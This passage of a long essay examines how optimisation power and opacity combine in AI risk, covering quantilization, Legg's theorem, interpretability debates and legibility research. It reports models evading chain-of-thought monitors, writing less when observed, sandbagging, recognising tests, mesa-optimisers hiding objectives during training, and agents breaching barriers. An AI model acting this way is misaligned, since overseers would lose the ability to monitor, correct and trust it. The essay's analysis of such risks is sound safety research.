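Keeping the top 1% guarantees at least 6.6 bits of optimisation, measured against the trusted distribution. Each further bit halves $q$ and doubles the bound, so in this example the bound stops guaranteeing anything at about 10 bits. If the trusted distribution caused disaster only once in a billion actions, the limit would be about 30 bits, but evidence for such a low rate is hard to get. By the same statistical rule as in a drug trial, 3,000 human decisions without a disaster support only an upper limit of 1 in 1,000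 on the disaster rate.

Using the quantilizer repeatedly also weakens the guarantee. If each choice carries a separate risk of up to 0.1, the bound on the total risk reaches 1 after ten choices. The guarantee can fail sooner if the harm comes from a combination of actions. Two successive quantilized choices can make a harmful pair up to $100\times100$, or 10,000, times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. A designer can avoid this multiplication by quantilizing over whole plans, but then needs a trusted distribution of whole plans.

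According to *When to use quantilization*, quantilization is best when some actions are fairly common among people and much better than the average human action. Without such actions, plain imitation does better. The analysis treats fully general, autonomous tasks as a harder case, because even actions people demonstrate may have complex effects later.

In practice, the trusted distribution might come from a neural network trained to imitate people. The proof would still hold for the network's own distribution, but the safety record would come from people's actions, not the network's. If the network occasionally proposed something no person would do, the quantilizer might select it for its high score. Designers can therefore use the method without knowing which actions are harmful, but they still need evidence that the source of the actions is safe.

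### Why chess programs are harmless

Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion, was a strong optimiser that its builders understood in detail. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, claims that Deep Blue's engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant and predicted with some confidence how changing a number would change its play.

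AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind introduced in 2017, is much more opaque than Deep Blue. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess, and by playing against itself it trained a neural network with millions of weights to judge positions. Researchers have since found signals in the network that correspond to familiar chess ideas, such as king safety, but nobody can explain it number by number as Deep Blue's engineers could explain their program. AlphaZero is also far stronger. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the best conventional chess programs, it won 155 and lost 6.

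AlphaZero is more powerful and more opaque than Deep Blue, but it is no more dangerous, because both programs can produce only chess moves, which do no damage outside the game. Danger therefore depends on a system's scope of action as well as its power and opacity.

Two things confine AlphaZero. Its output goes only to a chessboard, and its search covers only chess positions. If someone connected the program to a bank's payment system, it would still consider only chess moves, because its model of the world contains no banks. It can't look for a way around a restriction that its model doesn't represent.

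A general-purpose agent lacks this second kind of confinement. It may know a lot about computers, companies and people, and there may be only a technical barrier between its outputs and the rest of the world. The barrier then has to hold even if the agent searches for ways past it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got past the barriers meant to keep them apart. A system's actual scope depends on whether its barriers work, whatever scope its designers intended.

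A simple system can also have a wide scope, as Robodebt did. A medical model that only displays a number on a screen has a wide scope if hospitals act on that number for millions of patients. What a system can affect therefore depends on both its outputs and what people and machines do with them.

### Opaque parts inside an understood system

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people can use opaque components to build a system whose functions they understand. He expected advanced AI to be many services, each with a limited task, instead of a single agent with its own goals. Developers can know what task they trained a component for, what information it receives, what resources it has and where its outputs go, even if they don't know how it computes its answers.

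The neural network in a translation service, for example, may be as opaque as any other, but the service takes in text in one language and returns text in another. Its developers can compare its output with human translations. If the service has no access to email or money, they don't need to understand its weights to know that it can't send a message or make a payment. Developers can also separate the system that writes a plan from the system that criticises it and from the people who decide whether to carry it out.

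The reasoning that makes London's position attractive also applies to a whole system. Each component has a specified use, so people can test it for that use, and its limited scope reduces the harm from any failure the tests miss. People can safely use something they don't understand if they understand enough about what surrounds it, contrary to a common argument for full interpretability.

The main objection is that general agents aren't confined in this way. The function of an agent that does whatever its user asks on a computer is harder to state than that of a translation service. Such an agent may write and run programs, browse the internet and use its owner's passwords. Its developers can test only a tiny share of the tasks users will give it, and some of the access that makes it useful also makes its failures more harmful. Customers who want a job done from start to finish may prefer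 this sort of agent to a set of services that a person has to connect.

Drexler reasonably replies that a wide range of abilities doesn't require a single system that has them all. A company could offer translation, programming and planning as separate services, and give each task only the access it needs. Developers could build AI this way, but they are already selling general agents with broad access. The approach may also be less secure than it looks if the components are strong optimisers. A planning service with no access to the outside world still affects it through the people who follow its plans, so the confinement depends on their ability to reject bad plans.

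## How optimisation makes systems harder to understand, and opacity hides optimisation

In a thought experiment, an optimiser can become stronger without becoming harder to understand, but engineers may not be able to achieve this. If more power always brings more opacity, nobody can build a general system that is both very powerful and transparent, and thought experiments about fully understood optimisers are a poor guide to real ones. People might also underestimate the optimisation power of a system that nobody understands.

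In narrow domains, a system can clearly be a powerful optimiser without being opaque, since a program can play perfect checkers by a method its programmers understand. It is uncertain whether this is also possible for systems that can learn almost anything.

### A proof that general predictors are complex

An agent that chooses actions for their results has to predict those results, so a limit on prediction also limits agents. Shane Legg proved such a limit in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He asked whether a short program could learn to predict almost any sequence, given unlimited time and data.

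His sequences are endless strings of 0s and 1s that some computer program can produce. The *complexity* of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it, so an endless alternation of 1 and 0 has very low complexity. A *predictor* is a program that reads the beginning of a sequence and guesses the next bit, and it learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that any predictor $p$ that can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$ must itself have a complexity $K(p)$ of about $n$ or more:

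$$K(p) > n - c$$

Here $c$ is a fixed number of bits that doesn't depend on $p$ or $n$. The proof is a diagonal argument, which builds a sequence designed to contradict the predictor at every step:

1. Take any predictor. Make the first bit of a new sequence the opposite of its first guess. Show it that bit, make the second bit the opposite of its next guess, and continue forever.
2. The predictor gets every bit wrong, so it never learns this sequence.
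3. A program can produce the sequence by running a copy of the predictor and reversing each guess. The reversing takes only a few extra instructions, so the sequence is at most $c$ bits more complex than the predictor.
4. Suppose the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It can't learn this one, so this one must have a complexity above $n$. The predictor's own complexity is then above $n-c$.

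For example, suppose a predictor starts by guessing 0 and afterwards always guesses that the last bit will repeat. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, every guess is wrong. A better predictor would detect the alternation, but the same construction produces another sequence on which that predictor is always wrong.

Legg also proved that we cannot identify the most general predictors by mathematical proof, using an argument similar to one Gregory Chaitin used for Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Suppose someone wants to prove that a particular predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to a million. They could write a program that checks all possible proofs in order until it finds one, then prints the predictor that the proof is about. This program is short, because it contains the rules of the formal system, which have a fixed length, and the number one million, which takes 20 bits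 to write. If it found a proof, the program would be a short description of a predictor whose complexity has to be about a million bits. This is a contradiction, so the search never finds a proof, even though such predictors exist.

Legg estimated that for reasonable formal systems the limit applies once $n$ is around 1,000 bits. He concluded that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental, which is roughly how companies develop AI now.

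### Complexity is not opacity

The theorem sets a minimum length for a predictor, but a long program may still be easy to understand. Legg's construction of a predictor that nearly meets the minimum is an example. It runs every program of up to $n$ bits in parallel and waits until $h$ of them have each produced one more bit than the predictor has seen, where $h$ is the number of such programs that go on producing output forever. It then picks a program whose output matches the sequence so far and copies that program's next bit. The method is short to describe, and nearly all of the predictor's complexity is in the number $h$, which takes about $n$ bits to write down. Someone could understand how the predictor works and why it succeeds without being able to calculate $h$.

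Sequences that require a complex predictor are also practically impossible to compute. Legg proved that one fixed, short predictor eventually learns every sequence that some program can produce in fewer than $2^n$ steps up to the $n$th bit, a limit of about $10^{30}$ steps by the hundredth bit. No real task involves predicting every sequence that is harder to compute than this.

That short predictor is useless in practice, however, because after seeing 100 bits it runs more than $10^{30}$ programs for more than $10^{30}$ steps each. A real learner has to find shortcuts suited to its environment, and the theorem doesn't determine how complicated those shortcuts must be. Legg points out that his diagonal argument still works if complexity includes running time, so every fast predictor fails on some sequence that is about as fast to compute. But a program has to run the predictor to produce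 that sequence, which an opponent with a copy of the system might do but the weather does not.

Legg's theorem is about how complex a predictor is *before* it sees any data, and it doesn't imply that a system must be as complex as anything it learns. Legg shows that a simple predictor can learn some sequences far more complex than itself. For example, one short program can learn any string that repeats forever, however long and random the string is. Afterwards its memory contains a copy of the string, so the program and its memory together are complex. For neural networks, the point that matters is that a system has to store whatever it has learned, which doesn't require Legg's theorem.

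### Whether capable learners end up inscrutable

Cole Wyeth, in *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), doubts that people could have built AI from something more readable than the huge grids of numbers inside a neural network. Yudkowsky and others often complain that modern AI consists of these "giant inscrutable matrices", which suggests that a more readable design was possible. Wyeth thinks that someone could write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise.

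Wyeth calls this intuitive speculation and gives several reasons for it. One is the history of neural networks, which have fairly short training programs but very complicated trained weights. Others are Legg's theorem and Blum's speedup theorem. Blum's theorem shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them, another is much faster on nearly all inputs. A reader of the essay explains that the faster programs in the proof save time by replacing long calculations with stored answers, so better performance comes with a longer program.

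The remaining reason is that a perfectly compressed file looks random, because it has no patterns left in it. If understanding the world means compressing what one knows about it, then a mind that understood the world very well would also look random. But someone with the right program can unpack a compressed file and read it. The argument therefore shows that raw weights will look meaningless, which is uncontroversial, but leaves open whether interpretability tools could unpack them.

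Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reached a similar conclusion by considering how complex the world is. He asked whether a fact such as "tyres are usually black" appears in the source code of a readable AI. If it does, programmers have to write down an enormous number of such facts and their exceptions, and the code becomes too big for anyone to follow. If it doesn't, the code must describe a learning algorithm that discovers the fact. Such an algorithm can be short and clear but still produce an inscrutable model, as Yudkowsky thinks happened with GPT-3, a 2020 language model.

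This is a good argument that nobody can read all of a general system's knowledge, but some questions about the system may still be answerable. A library's catalogue lets a visitor find a particular book, even though the library contains more than anyone can read. A learning algorithm could in principle produce knowledge in a format that people can search, but GPT-3's training did nothing to encourage this.

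Perhaps only the system's model of the world has to be opaque. A superhuman system will know things that people don't, but people may be able to accept this if they can read its objective. AIXI has a simple objective that is separate from its vast collection of hypotheses about the world, whereas current language models mix knowledge and decision-making in the same network. Researchers would also have to define the objective in terms of the system's own learned concepts, and attempts to specify a diamond maximiser failed on this problem.

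As with the Outcome Pump, even a perfectly readable objective may not reveal much about what a system will do. Suppose a system's objective is to make paperclips, and it comes to believe that it is in a simulation whose operators will make paperclips outside the simulation if it floods a city. Reviewers would correctly read the objective as "make paperclips" but have no reason to expect a flood. To predict the flood, they would need to understand at least the beliefs that connect the objective to the action.

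Another approach would make it less important to be able to read the finished system. Engineers write secure software by restricting how they write it, rather than writing it freely and looking for flaws afterwards. Melo and colleagues' systems built from proven components follow the same principle. AI researchers could similarly look for a training method that produces only systems with a certain safety property, so that nobody has to find the property in the weights.

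Wyeth also thinks that safety has to be part of an algorithm's design, and that a short algorithm isn't necessarily safer than a complicated one that optimises the same thing. But nobody knows a restricted method that produces a general learner with a worthwhile guarantee about its behaviour in the world. If someone found one, a system could be powerful and opaque in most of its details, yet still safe in the respect that the guarantee covers.

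A commenter on Wyeth's essay adds that people who understand an AI system can improve it much more easily. Transparency might therefore increase optimisation power, the opposite of the relationship Wyeth describes. Both effects could occur together if researchers use what they understand about today's system to build a stronger one they understand less.

### Are neural networks worse than the alternatives?

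Wentworth, who proposed retargeting an AI's search process, argues in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* (2022) that much of the apparent readability of methods based on logic, probability or explicit causes, compared with deep learning, is an illusion. His example is a small causal model in which the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which makes the pavement wet and therefore slippery. People can follow the model only because somebody labelled its variables with words such as "rain" and "sprinkler". The mathematics doesn't use these labels, so if random strings replaced them, the program would behave in the same way but a reader would have no idea what it was about.

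According to Wentworth, interpretability researchers try to find out what a neural network's internal variables stand for in the world, for example by looking for a neuron that responds to trees. Even in a causal model with a variable labelled "tree", someone would still have to check that the variable tracks trees. Wentworth suggests that people are a little lucky that neural networks are winning, because nobody is tempted to think they understand an unlabelled grid of numbers.

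Byrnes replied that the title of Wentworth's essay is too strong, because the number of unlabelled parts matters. If a probabilistic program solves a problem with 5 parameters and a neural network needs 5,000, the program is easier to understand. If the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is readable in practice. The readable examples are small because people designed them by hand for small problems. Byrnes expects a causal model of the whole world, learned from data, to have billions of unlabelled nodes.

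The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn argues in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023) that AI systems are hard to understand because of what they learn. Human writing covers everything that exists and many things that don't, so any system that predicts it as well as GPT-4 does will contain an understanding of all this, which makes the system hard to interpret. 1a3orn also argues that matrices are easier to interpret than any other known route to general intelligence. Digital weights can be copied and examined freely, and they operate in sync. Neurons in a brain fire at different times, and measuring the strength of a single connection can take a huge effort.

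Nobody can test the central prediction yet, because no other kind of system predicts text as well as neural networks do. Even if it is right about the knowledge as a whole, the method may matter more than it implies. OpenAI has shown, by changing how it trains neural networks, that two networks about equally good at the same task can differ in how easy they are to understand.

### What training for correct answers does to readability

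The strongest evidence that optimisation can itself reduce transparency comes from an experiment with older models. For *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model from the GPT-4 family on primary-school maths problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The model got much better at the problems, but its written solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, even when the answers were right.

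They then gave people solutions from different stages of training, with 45 seconds to judge whether each was correct. People reliably told good solutions from bad ones when the solutions came from before the training, but were slower and less accurate with those from later stages. The decline was greatest on problems that the model couldn't reliably solve, where people most needed to catch its mistakes.

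The same model became both more accurate and less legible, so differences between companies or designs cannot explain the result. Not all training necessarily has this effect. The reward here did not depend on whether the solutions were readable, and Kirchner and colleagues found that a different reward could preserve legibility, although accuracy then improved less.

A large comparison of newer models shows a weaker and less regular pattern. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026), Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito collected 84,396 pieces of written reasoning from 12 models on maths, science and logic problems. They showed the beginnings of each piece to much weaker models and tested whether those models could then reach the right answer. If they could, the reasoning probably contained the steps that a less capable reader needs.

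The more accurate models tended to write less useful reasoning, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of the questions correctly but ranked 11th out of 12 for usefulness. But Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which tied for third in accuracy at 70%, ranked first and third for usefulness. The correlation between the 12 models' overall rankings for accuracy and usefulness is only about −0.17. Twelve models from several companies are also too few to separate the effect of ability from differences in training. Roytburg and colleagues had to leave out the leading commercial models because their makers show outsiders only summaries of the models' reasoning.

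A more dramatic finding has not replicated well. Jose (2025) reported in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* that DeepSeek-R1 often lapsed into gibberish as it reasoned. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist repeated the test with the same code but a different company running the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to about 2.3, and no answer scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in Jose's paper.

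The model also got more answers fully correct on the second service, 40.5% instead of 36.6%. On the questions that had produced the worst gibberish, its error rate fell from 78% to 48%. This suggests that the original company was running the model badly and that the gibberish was a fault, not a private language in which the model reasoned better. Jose agreed that the paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims, but added that a model might still get some use out of reasoning that people can't read, even if it would do better with readable reasoning.

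### When the model needs to write less

A chain of thought can be readable and still leave out important steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores *legibility*, which is whether a person can follow the text, separately from *coverage*, which is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. A chain of thought in a language the reader doesn't know could have full coverage but no legibility. A fluent one that omits the decisive step is more worrying, because it looks complete.

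In September 2026, OpenAI warned in its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade the company's chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. The model's system card, as quoted by The Stack, describes a "substantial decrease" from earlier models in how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

Part of the change is that Astra has more control over what it writes. *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, an article in the Financial Express, gives OpenAI's results for instructions that asked models to alter their reasoning in some way. On reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), the models complied at these rates:

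| Model | Followed instructions about its reasoning |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Following instructions is usually useful, but here it makes the reasoning less of a by-product and more something the model can shape. In some tests, OpenAI also told Astra that it was being observed, and Astra sometimes wrote much less. According to the Financial Express, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only commands to software tools, with no written reasoning.

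OpenAI cautions that the findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring, and says that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. The company also found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. It infers from this that evasion may be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning, because the model still has to work through hard problems in writing.

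That limit may not last. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how much OpenAI's models could do without writing any reasoning and how well they could control the reasoning they wrote. The first ability improved as models got better at predicting text during initial training, and with some design changes. The second could increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text generated by other models. The researchers acknowledge that neither ability measures monitorability directly, but based on both, they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

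This is a plausible mechanism linking power to opacity. A person learning long division writes out every step, while an expert does most of it mentally. If a stronger model can do more of its calculation internally, it may likewise reveal less in writing, even without trying to hide anything. The newest result fits this trend, with GPT-6.2 Astra better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests, according to the OpenAI system card that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks that, for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions could still catch some attempts at sabotage or escape.

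### The price of a readable system

If the mechanism is only a tendency, developers may be able to resist it by giving up some of the system's ability in exchange for transparency. Kirchner and colleagues measured one such trade-off. They trained a large model in two roles alongside a small verifier model. The large model earned reward for convincing the verifier, using solutions with correct answers in its "helpful" role and wrong answers in its "sneaky" role. Between rounds, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds, so that it learned to resist the misleading solutions.

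By the end of training, people could judge the helpful solutions as easily as those from before it, and the model was substantially more accurate than at the start. It was still less accurate than the version trained only for correct answers, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call the *legibility tax*. They suggest that developers might avoid this tax by letting a model reason without constraints on legibility and then write a separate proof that people can use to check the answer. The reasoning that produced the answer would still be opaque.

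The method also depended on the difference in size between the two models. It worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's computing power. With a verifier ten times smaller than that range, training became unstable and produced weak, hard-to-read solutions. When the two models were the same size, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. The researchers could not rule out that better settings would have helped in both cases. But if the method does fail with a very weak verifier, it may also fail to make a system legible to people once the system is far enough ahead of them.

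A network that gives legible answers can still be hard to understand internally. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the network itself easier to understand. They trained small language models in which nearly all the weights had to be zero, so each neuron had only a few connections instead of the great many it would have in an ordinary network. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in code with the same kind of mark that opened it, they could then isolate a small group of connected parts that performed the task, and often explain what each part did.

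Making the weights sparser made a model of a given size easier to understand but less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, which is evidence against a fixed link between power and opacity. But Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and leading language models are thousands of times larger. Sparse networks also use hardware inefficiently. A developer racing competitors therefore has a strong reason to avoid them, so the most powerful systems on sale may be more opaque than the technology requires.

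### Optimisers that nobody wrote

Opacity matters in a different way if training produces an optimiser that its developers didn't write and don't know about. Evan Hubinger and colleagues analysed this possibility in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Training is itself an optimiser, because it searches possible settings of a network for ones that make few errors. The resulting network may only apply a large set of learned responses, or it may search through possible plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Hubinger and colleagues call the second kind of network a *mesa-optimiser*, and its objective may differ from the one that developers used in training.

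They compare training to evolution, which selected organisms for leaving descendants and produced people, who make plans to get many other things and often use contraception. Training could favour an internal search because a network can't store a separate response for every situation it might meet. A compact procedure for working out what to do takes less space and copes better with new situations. If this is right, learned optimisers are most likely where developers want powerful and flexible behaviour.

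A maze experiment shows how a learned objective can go unnoticed. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to guide a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese that was always near the top right-hand corner. Reaching the corner earned the same reward as reaching the cheese, so the researchers could not tell from the network's success in training which of the two it had learned to pursue. When they moved the cheese, the mouse often went to the corner anyway.

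Other researchers later looked inside one of these networks and found a pattern of activity that they could alter to make the mouse largely ignore the cheese. 1a3orn recounts that the first and simplest method they tried worked, and that they speculated something equally simple might remove deception from more sophisticated models. Deception would probably be harder to remove, because cheese is a visible object in a small maze and the researchers already knew to look for it. It also remains unclear whether this network searches through plans. It could be following learned habits that make it behave as if it had a goal, and researchers don't yet understand the network well enough to tell which.

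An unknown objective also makes optimisation power hard to measure. Yudkowsky's formula for bits of optimisation requires ranking outcomes by the optimiser's own standard, and observers who use the wrong ranking can badly underestimate the system. For example, a chess program that is trying to lose looks no better than a random player if judged by its wins, but it may be very strong at its real objective, since forcing a reluctant opponent to deliver checkmate takes great skill. The Financial Express reports that OpenAI's tests of Astra found some examples of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly in an evaluation. An evaluator who can't tell deliberate failure from real failure will misjudge both the model's power and its aims.

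Hubinger and colleagues describe how a learned optimiser's good behaviour could mislead developers. The optimiser must have an objective that extends beyond the current round of training, and it must predict that training will change it if it performs badly and that this threat will eventually end. It then has a reason to pursue the developers' objective during training and its own afterwards. Its behaviour during training gives no warning, so developers would have to find its objective by inspection, as auditors at Anthropic did with an objective their colleagues had planted. Training a network against the detector used to find such an objective can teach the network to conceal the objective instead of giving it up.

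## How opacity and power combine: a model and the evidence

If a powerful optimiser can hide its objective from the people who train it, opacity should do more harm when power is high. Statisticians call this an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one factor depends on the level of the other. The two common ways to measure an interaction can give opposite results.

VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, illustrate this with the risk of lung cancer among people with and without exposure to asbestos:

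| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-smoker** | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| **Smoker** | 0.95% | 4.50% |

Asbestos raises a non-smoker's risk by 0.56 percentage points and a smoker's by 3.55. The *additive scale* compares these differences. If $p_{11}$ is the risk with both factors, $p_{10}$ and $p_{01}$ are the risks with only one, and $p_{00}$ is the risk with neither, the interaction on this scale is

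$$p_{11}-p_{10}-p_{01}+p_{00} = 2.99 \text{ percentage points}$$

This is positive, so smoking and asbestos together add more risk than the sum of what each adds alone.

The *ratio scale* compares multiples. Asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by 6.1 but a smoker's by only 4.7, and the interaction is one multiple divided by the other:

$$\frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}} = 0.78$$

A value below 1 means that the interaction is negative. Asbestos therefore matters more for smokers on one scale and less on the other.

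The right scale depends on the decision. Suppose a council can clear asbestos from the homes of only 1,000 people, and doing so lowers their risk to that of people who were never exposed. The council would prevent about 36 cancers by choosing smokers and about 6 by choosing non-smokers. Asbestos multiplies the risk by more in non-smokers, so a council that chose by ratio would clear their homes and save fewer lives. VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales, but they consider the additive scale always relevant to public health.

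They also point out that if both factors affect the risk, there must be an interaction on at least one scale. To see why, suppose there is none on either. Then $p_{11}=p_{10}+p_{01}-p_{00}$ and $p_{11}\,p_{00}=p_{10}\,p_{01}$. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

$$(p_{10}-p_{00})(p_{01}-p_{00})=0$$

so at least one of the factors does nothing. The bare claim that opacity and power interact therefore says little more than that both matter. A useful claim has to specify the scale and the direction.

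### A model of four systems

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't come from any published work. It supposes that a system does harm if it has a harmful objective and neither testing nor inspection catches the problem:

$$\text{expected harm} = 0.1 \times t \times i \times D$$

Here 0.1 is the chance that the system has a harmful objective, $t$ is the chance that black-box testing misses it, $i$ is the chance that inspection misses it, and $D$ is the damage that follows. Nobody can inspect an opaque system, so its $i$ is 1. Damage is measured relative to what a weak system would do, so a weak system's $D$ is 1.

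| | Damage | Testing misses | Inspection misses | Expected harm if transparent | Expected harm if opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak system** | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| **Powerful system** | 100 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 4 | 8 |

For example, the expected harm from the powerful transparent system is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 100, or 4.

Opacity adds 4 to the expected harm from the powerful system and only 0.009 to that from the weak one, but it multiplies the powerful system's harm by 2 and the weak system's by 10. As with smoking and asbestos, the interaction is positive on the additive scale and negative on the ratio scale. Two readers of this table could therefore disagree about whether opacity matters more in powerful systems or in weak ones, because one compares the harm it adds and the other compares the ratios.

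A regulator with few inspectors should use the additive scale. Inspecting one powerful system prevents as much expected harm as inspecting 444 weak ones, even though inspectors catch only half of the harmful objectives in powerful systems, compared with nine tenths in weak ones. For weak systems, the model fits London's defence of testing, since testing alone reduces expected harm to 0.01.

In this model, power increases both the probability of harm and its scale, whereas Grace and colleagues' black-box argument attributes the probability to opacity and the scale to power. The chance that an opaque system has a harmful objective and gets past its testers is 1% if the system is weak and 8% if it is powerful. Making the powerful opaque system weak would cut its expected harm from 8 to 0.01, while making it transparent would only halve it.

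That last comparison depends heavily on the share of harmful objectives that inspection misses in the powerful system. If that share is 1% instead of 50%, the expected harm from the powerful transparent system falls from 4 to 0.08. Removing opacity from the powerful opaque system then eliminates 99% of the expected harm, and removing power eliminates 99.9%, so either remedy would be nearly enough by itself.

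The algebra shows why this number matters so much. If $i_w$ and $i_p$ are the chances that inspection misses a harmful objective in the weak and the powerful system, the interaction on the ratio scale is

$$\frac{p_{11}\,p_{00}}{p_{10}\,p_{01}}=\frac{i_w}{i_p}$$

with expected harms in place of risks. The damage, the testing rates and the chance of a harmful objective all cancel. People can therefore disagree about how destructive a powerful system would be and still agree on whether transparency becomes more or less effective, proportionally, as systems get stronger. That depends only on how the reliability of inspection changes with power. The ratio is 0.2 in the first version of the model and 10 in the second.

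For transparency to bring the powerful system's expected harm down to that of the weak opaque one, inspection could miss at most 1 harmful objective in 800. The oversight games that Engels and colleagues studied suggest that miss rates rise as the gap in ability between a system and its inspectors grows, but neither those games nor the auditing experiment at Anthropic gives a value of $i_p$ for a system far stronger than its inspectors.

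### Why nobody can divide the blame

In the first version of the model, removing opacity eliminates 50% of the 8 units of harm, and removing power eliminates 99.9%. These percentages can't be read as the shares of harm that come from opacity and from power, because they add up to about 150%.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin explained the difficulty in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), which attacked attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment. If two men each lay bricks for a wall, he argued, their contributions can be measured by counting bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks, because each man's work depends on the other's. In the model, a harmful objective likewise does damage only if it gets past the tests and the inspectors, so the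 damage can't be divided into separate portions.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, but opacity's share of the harm still depends on which factor is added first. The powerful opaque system does 8,000 times as much expected harm as the weak transparent one. If opacity is added first, it multiplies the harm by 10, and power then multiplies it by 800. If power is added first, it multiplies the harm by 4,000, and opacity then multiplies it by 2. On a logarithmic scale, opacity's share is 26% in the first order and 8% in the second. The two orders would give the same share only if inspection reduced harm by the same factor in weak and powerful systems. Even then, opacity's share of the logarithm wouldn't be its share of the victims.

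Researchers often replace the question about shares of an outcome with one about shares of its *variation*, such as how much of the difference in harm between AI systems is associated with differences in opacity. Lewontin's objection is that the answer depends on which systems happen to exist, even when the causes of harm are the same. In the model, if every system is opaque and half are powerful, all the variation in harm comes from power, because opacity doesn't vary. If instead every system is powerful and half are opaque, all the variation comes from opacity.

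Holding one factor fixed can even increase the variation in expected harm. With one system of each kind in the first version of the model, the variance is about 11. If the developers of the transparent systems make them opaque too, the variance rises to about 16, even though the systems now differ only in power.

Lewontin was especially concerned about what people infer from such figures. Genes can account for all the variation in a trait within a population, yet a simple change in the environment may still alter the trait completely. Similarly, if nearly all powerful AI systems are opaque, opacity could explain almost none of the observed variation in harm among them. This would not be evidence that making them transparent would achieve little. People need to know the expected harm in each of the four cells, including the powerful transparent one, which has hardly any real examples.

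### What the model leaves out

Multiplying the two miss rates, as the model does, is right only if testing and inspection fail independently. If they tend to miss the same systems, then in the first version both checks could miss the same 30% to 50% of harmful objectives in the powerful system, depending on how much their misses overlap, and the expected harm could be from 3 to 5. The overlap matters more for the weak system, because if inspection misses the same 10% that testing misses, it prevents no harm.

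The checks can also help each other. If inspectors can tell from a system's internals that it has recognised a test, testers can distrust its good behaviour on that test. Suppose this cuts the rate at which testing misses harmful objectives in the powerful system from 0.8 to 0.4, while inspection still misses half. The expected harm with inspection falls from 4 to 2, so opacity now multiplies the harm by 4 instead of 2. Transparency then prevents 6 units of harm, but a calculation that treats inspection as a separate check would count only 4.

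The model also simplifies by fixing the chance of a harmful objective at 0.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems suggest the chance should rise with power, because an incomplete objective that is safe for a weak optimiser to pursue may become harmful when a strong one pursues it. Raising the chance to 0.5 for both powerful systems would multiply their expected harm by 5 but leave the ratio $i_w/i_p$ unchanged. Transparency could also lower the chance, if developers who understand a system give it a better objective. Opacity would then look worse than it does in the table.

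The model also assumes that people act on what they find. In Wiener's cases of late criticism, an inspection may find every problem but too late to prevent any of them. We can account for this by counting such late discoveries as misses. The value of $i_p$ then depends on the speed of the system and the authority of its inspectors, as well as on how readable its internals are.

### Can models tell when people are testing them?

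The model's testing rates also need support. A test could miss harmful objectives far more often in a powerful system because the system can do more than the test covers. More worryingly, the system might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. This would require the system to distinguish tests from real use and to act on the difference.

There is fairly strong evidence that language models can tell evaluations from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 language models the records of 746 conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. For an evaluation and a real session picked at random, the weakest models would rate the evaluation as more likely to be an evaluation about 76% of the time and the best model 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model did best in each of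 the three companies' families of closed models. OpenAI's three models, for instance, scored 78%, 80% and 83% in order of release.

Some of this success may come from recognising a style of writing. Li and colleagues found that every judge, whichever company had made it, rated sessions from one company's models as more like real use. In their test of this effect, the model that produced a session accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, and they applied a correction that removes part of the effect. They also chose the questions that best brought out each model's ability, because they wanted to measure what it could do. A model that can answer when asked may never consider the question during a task.

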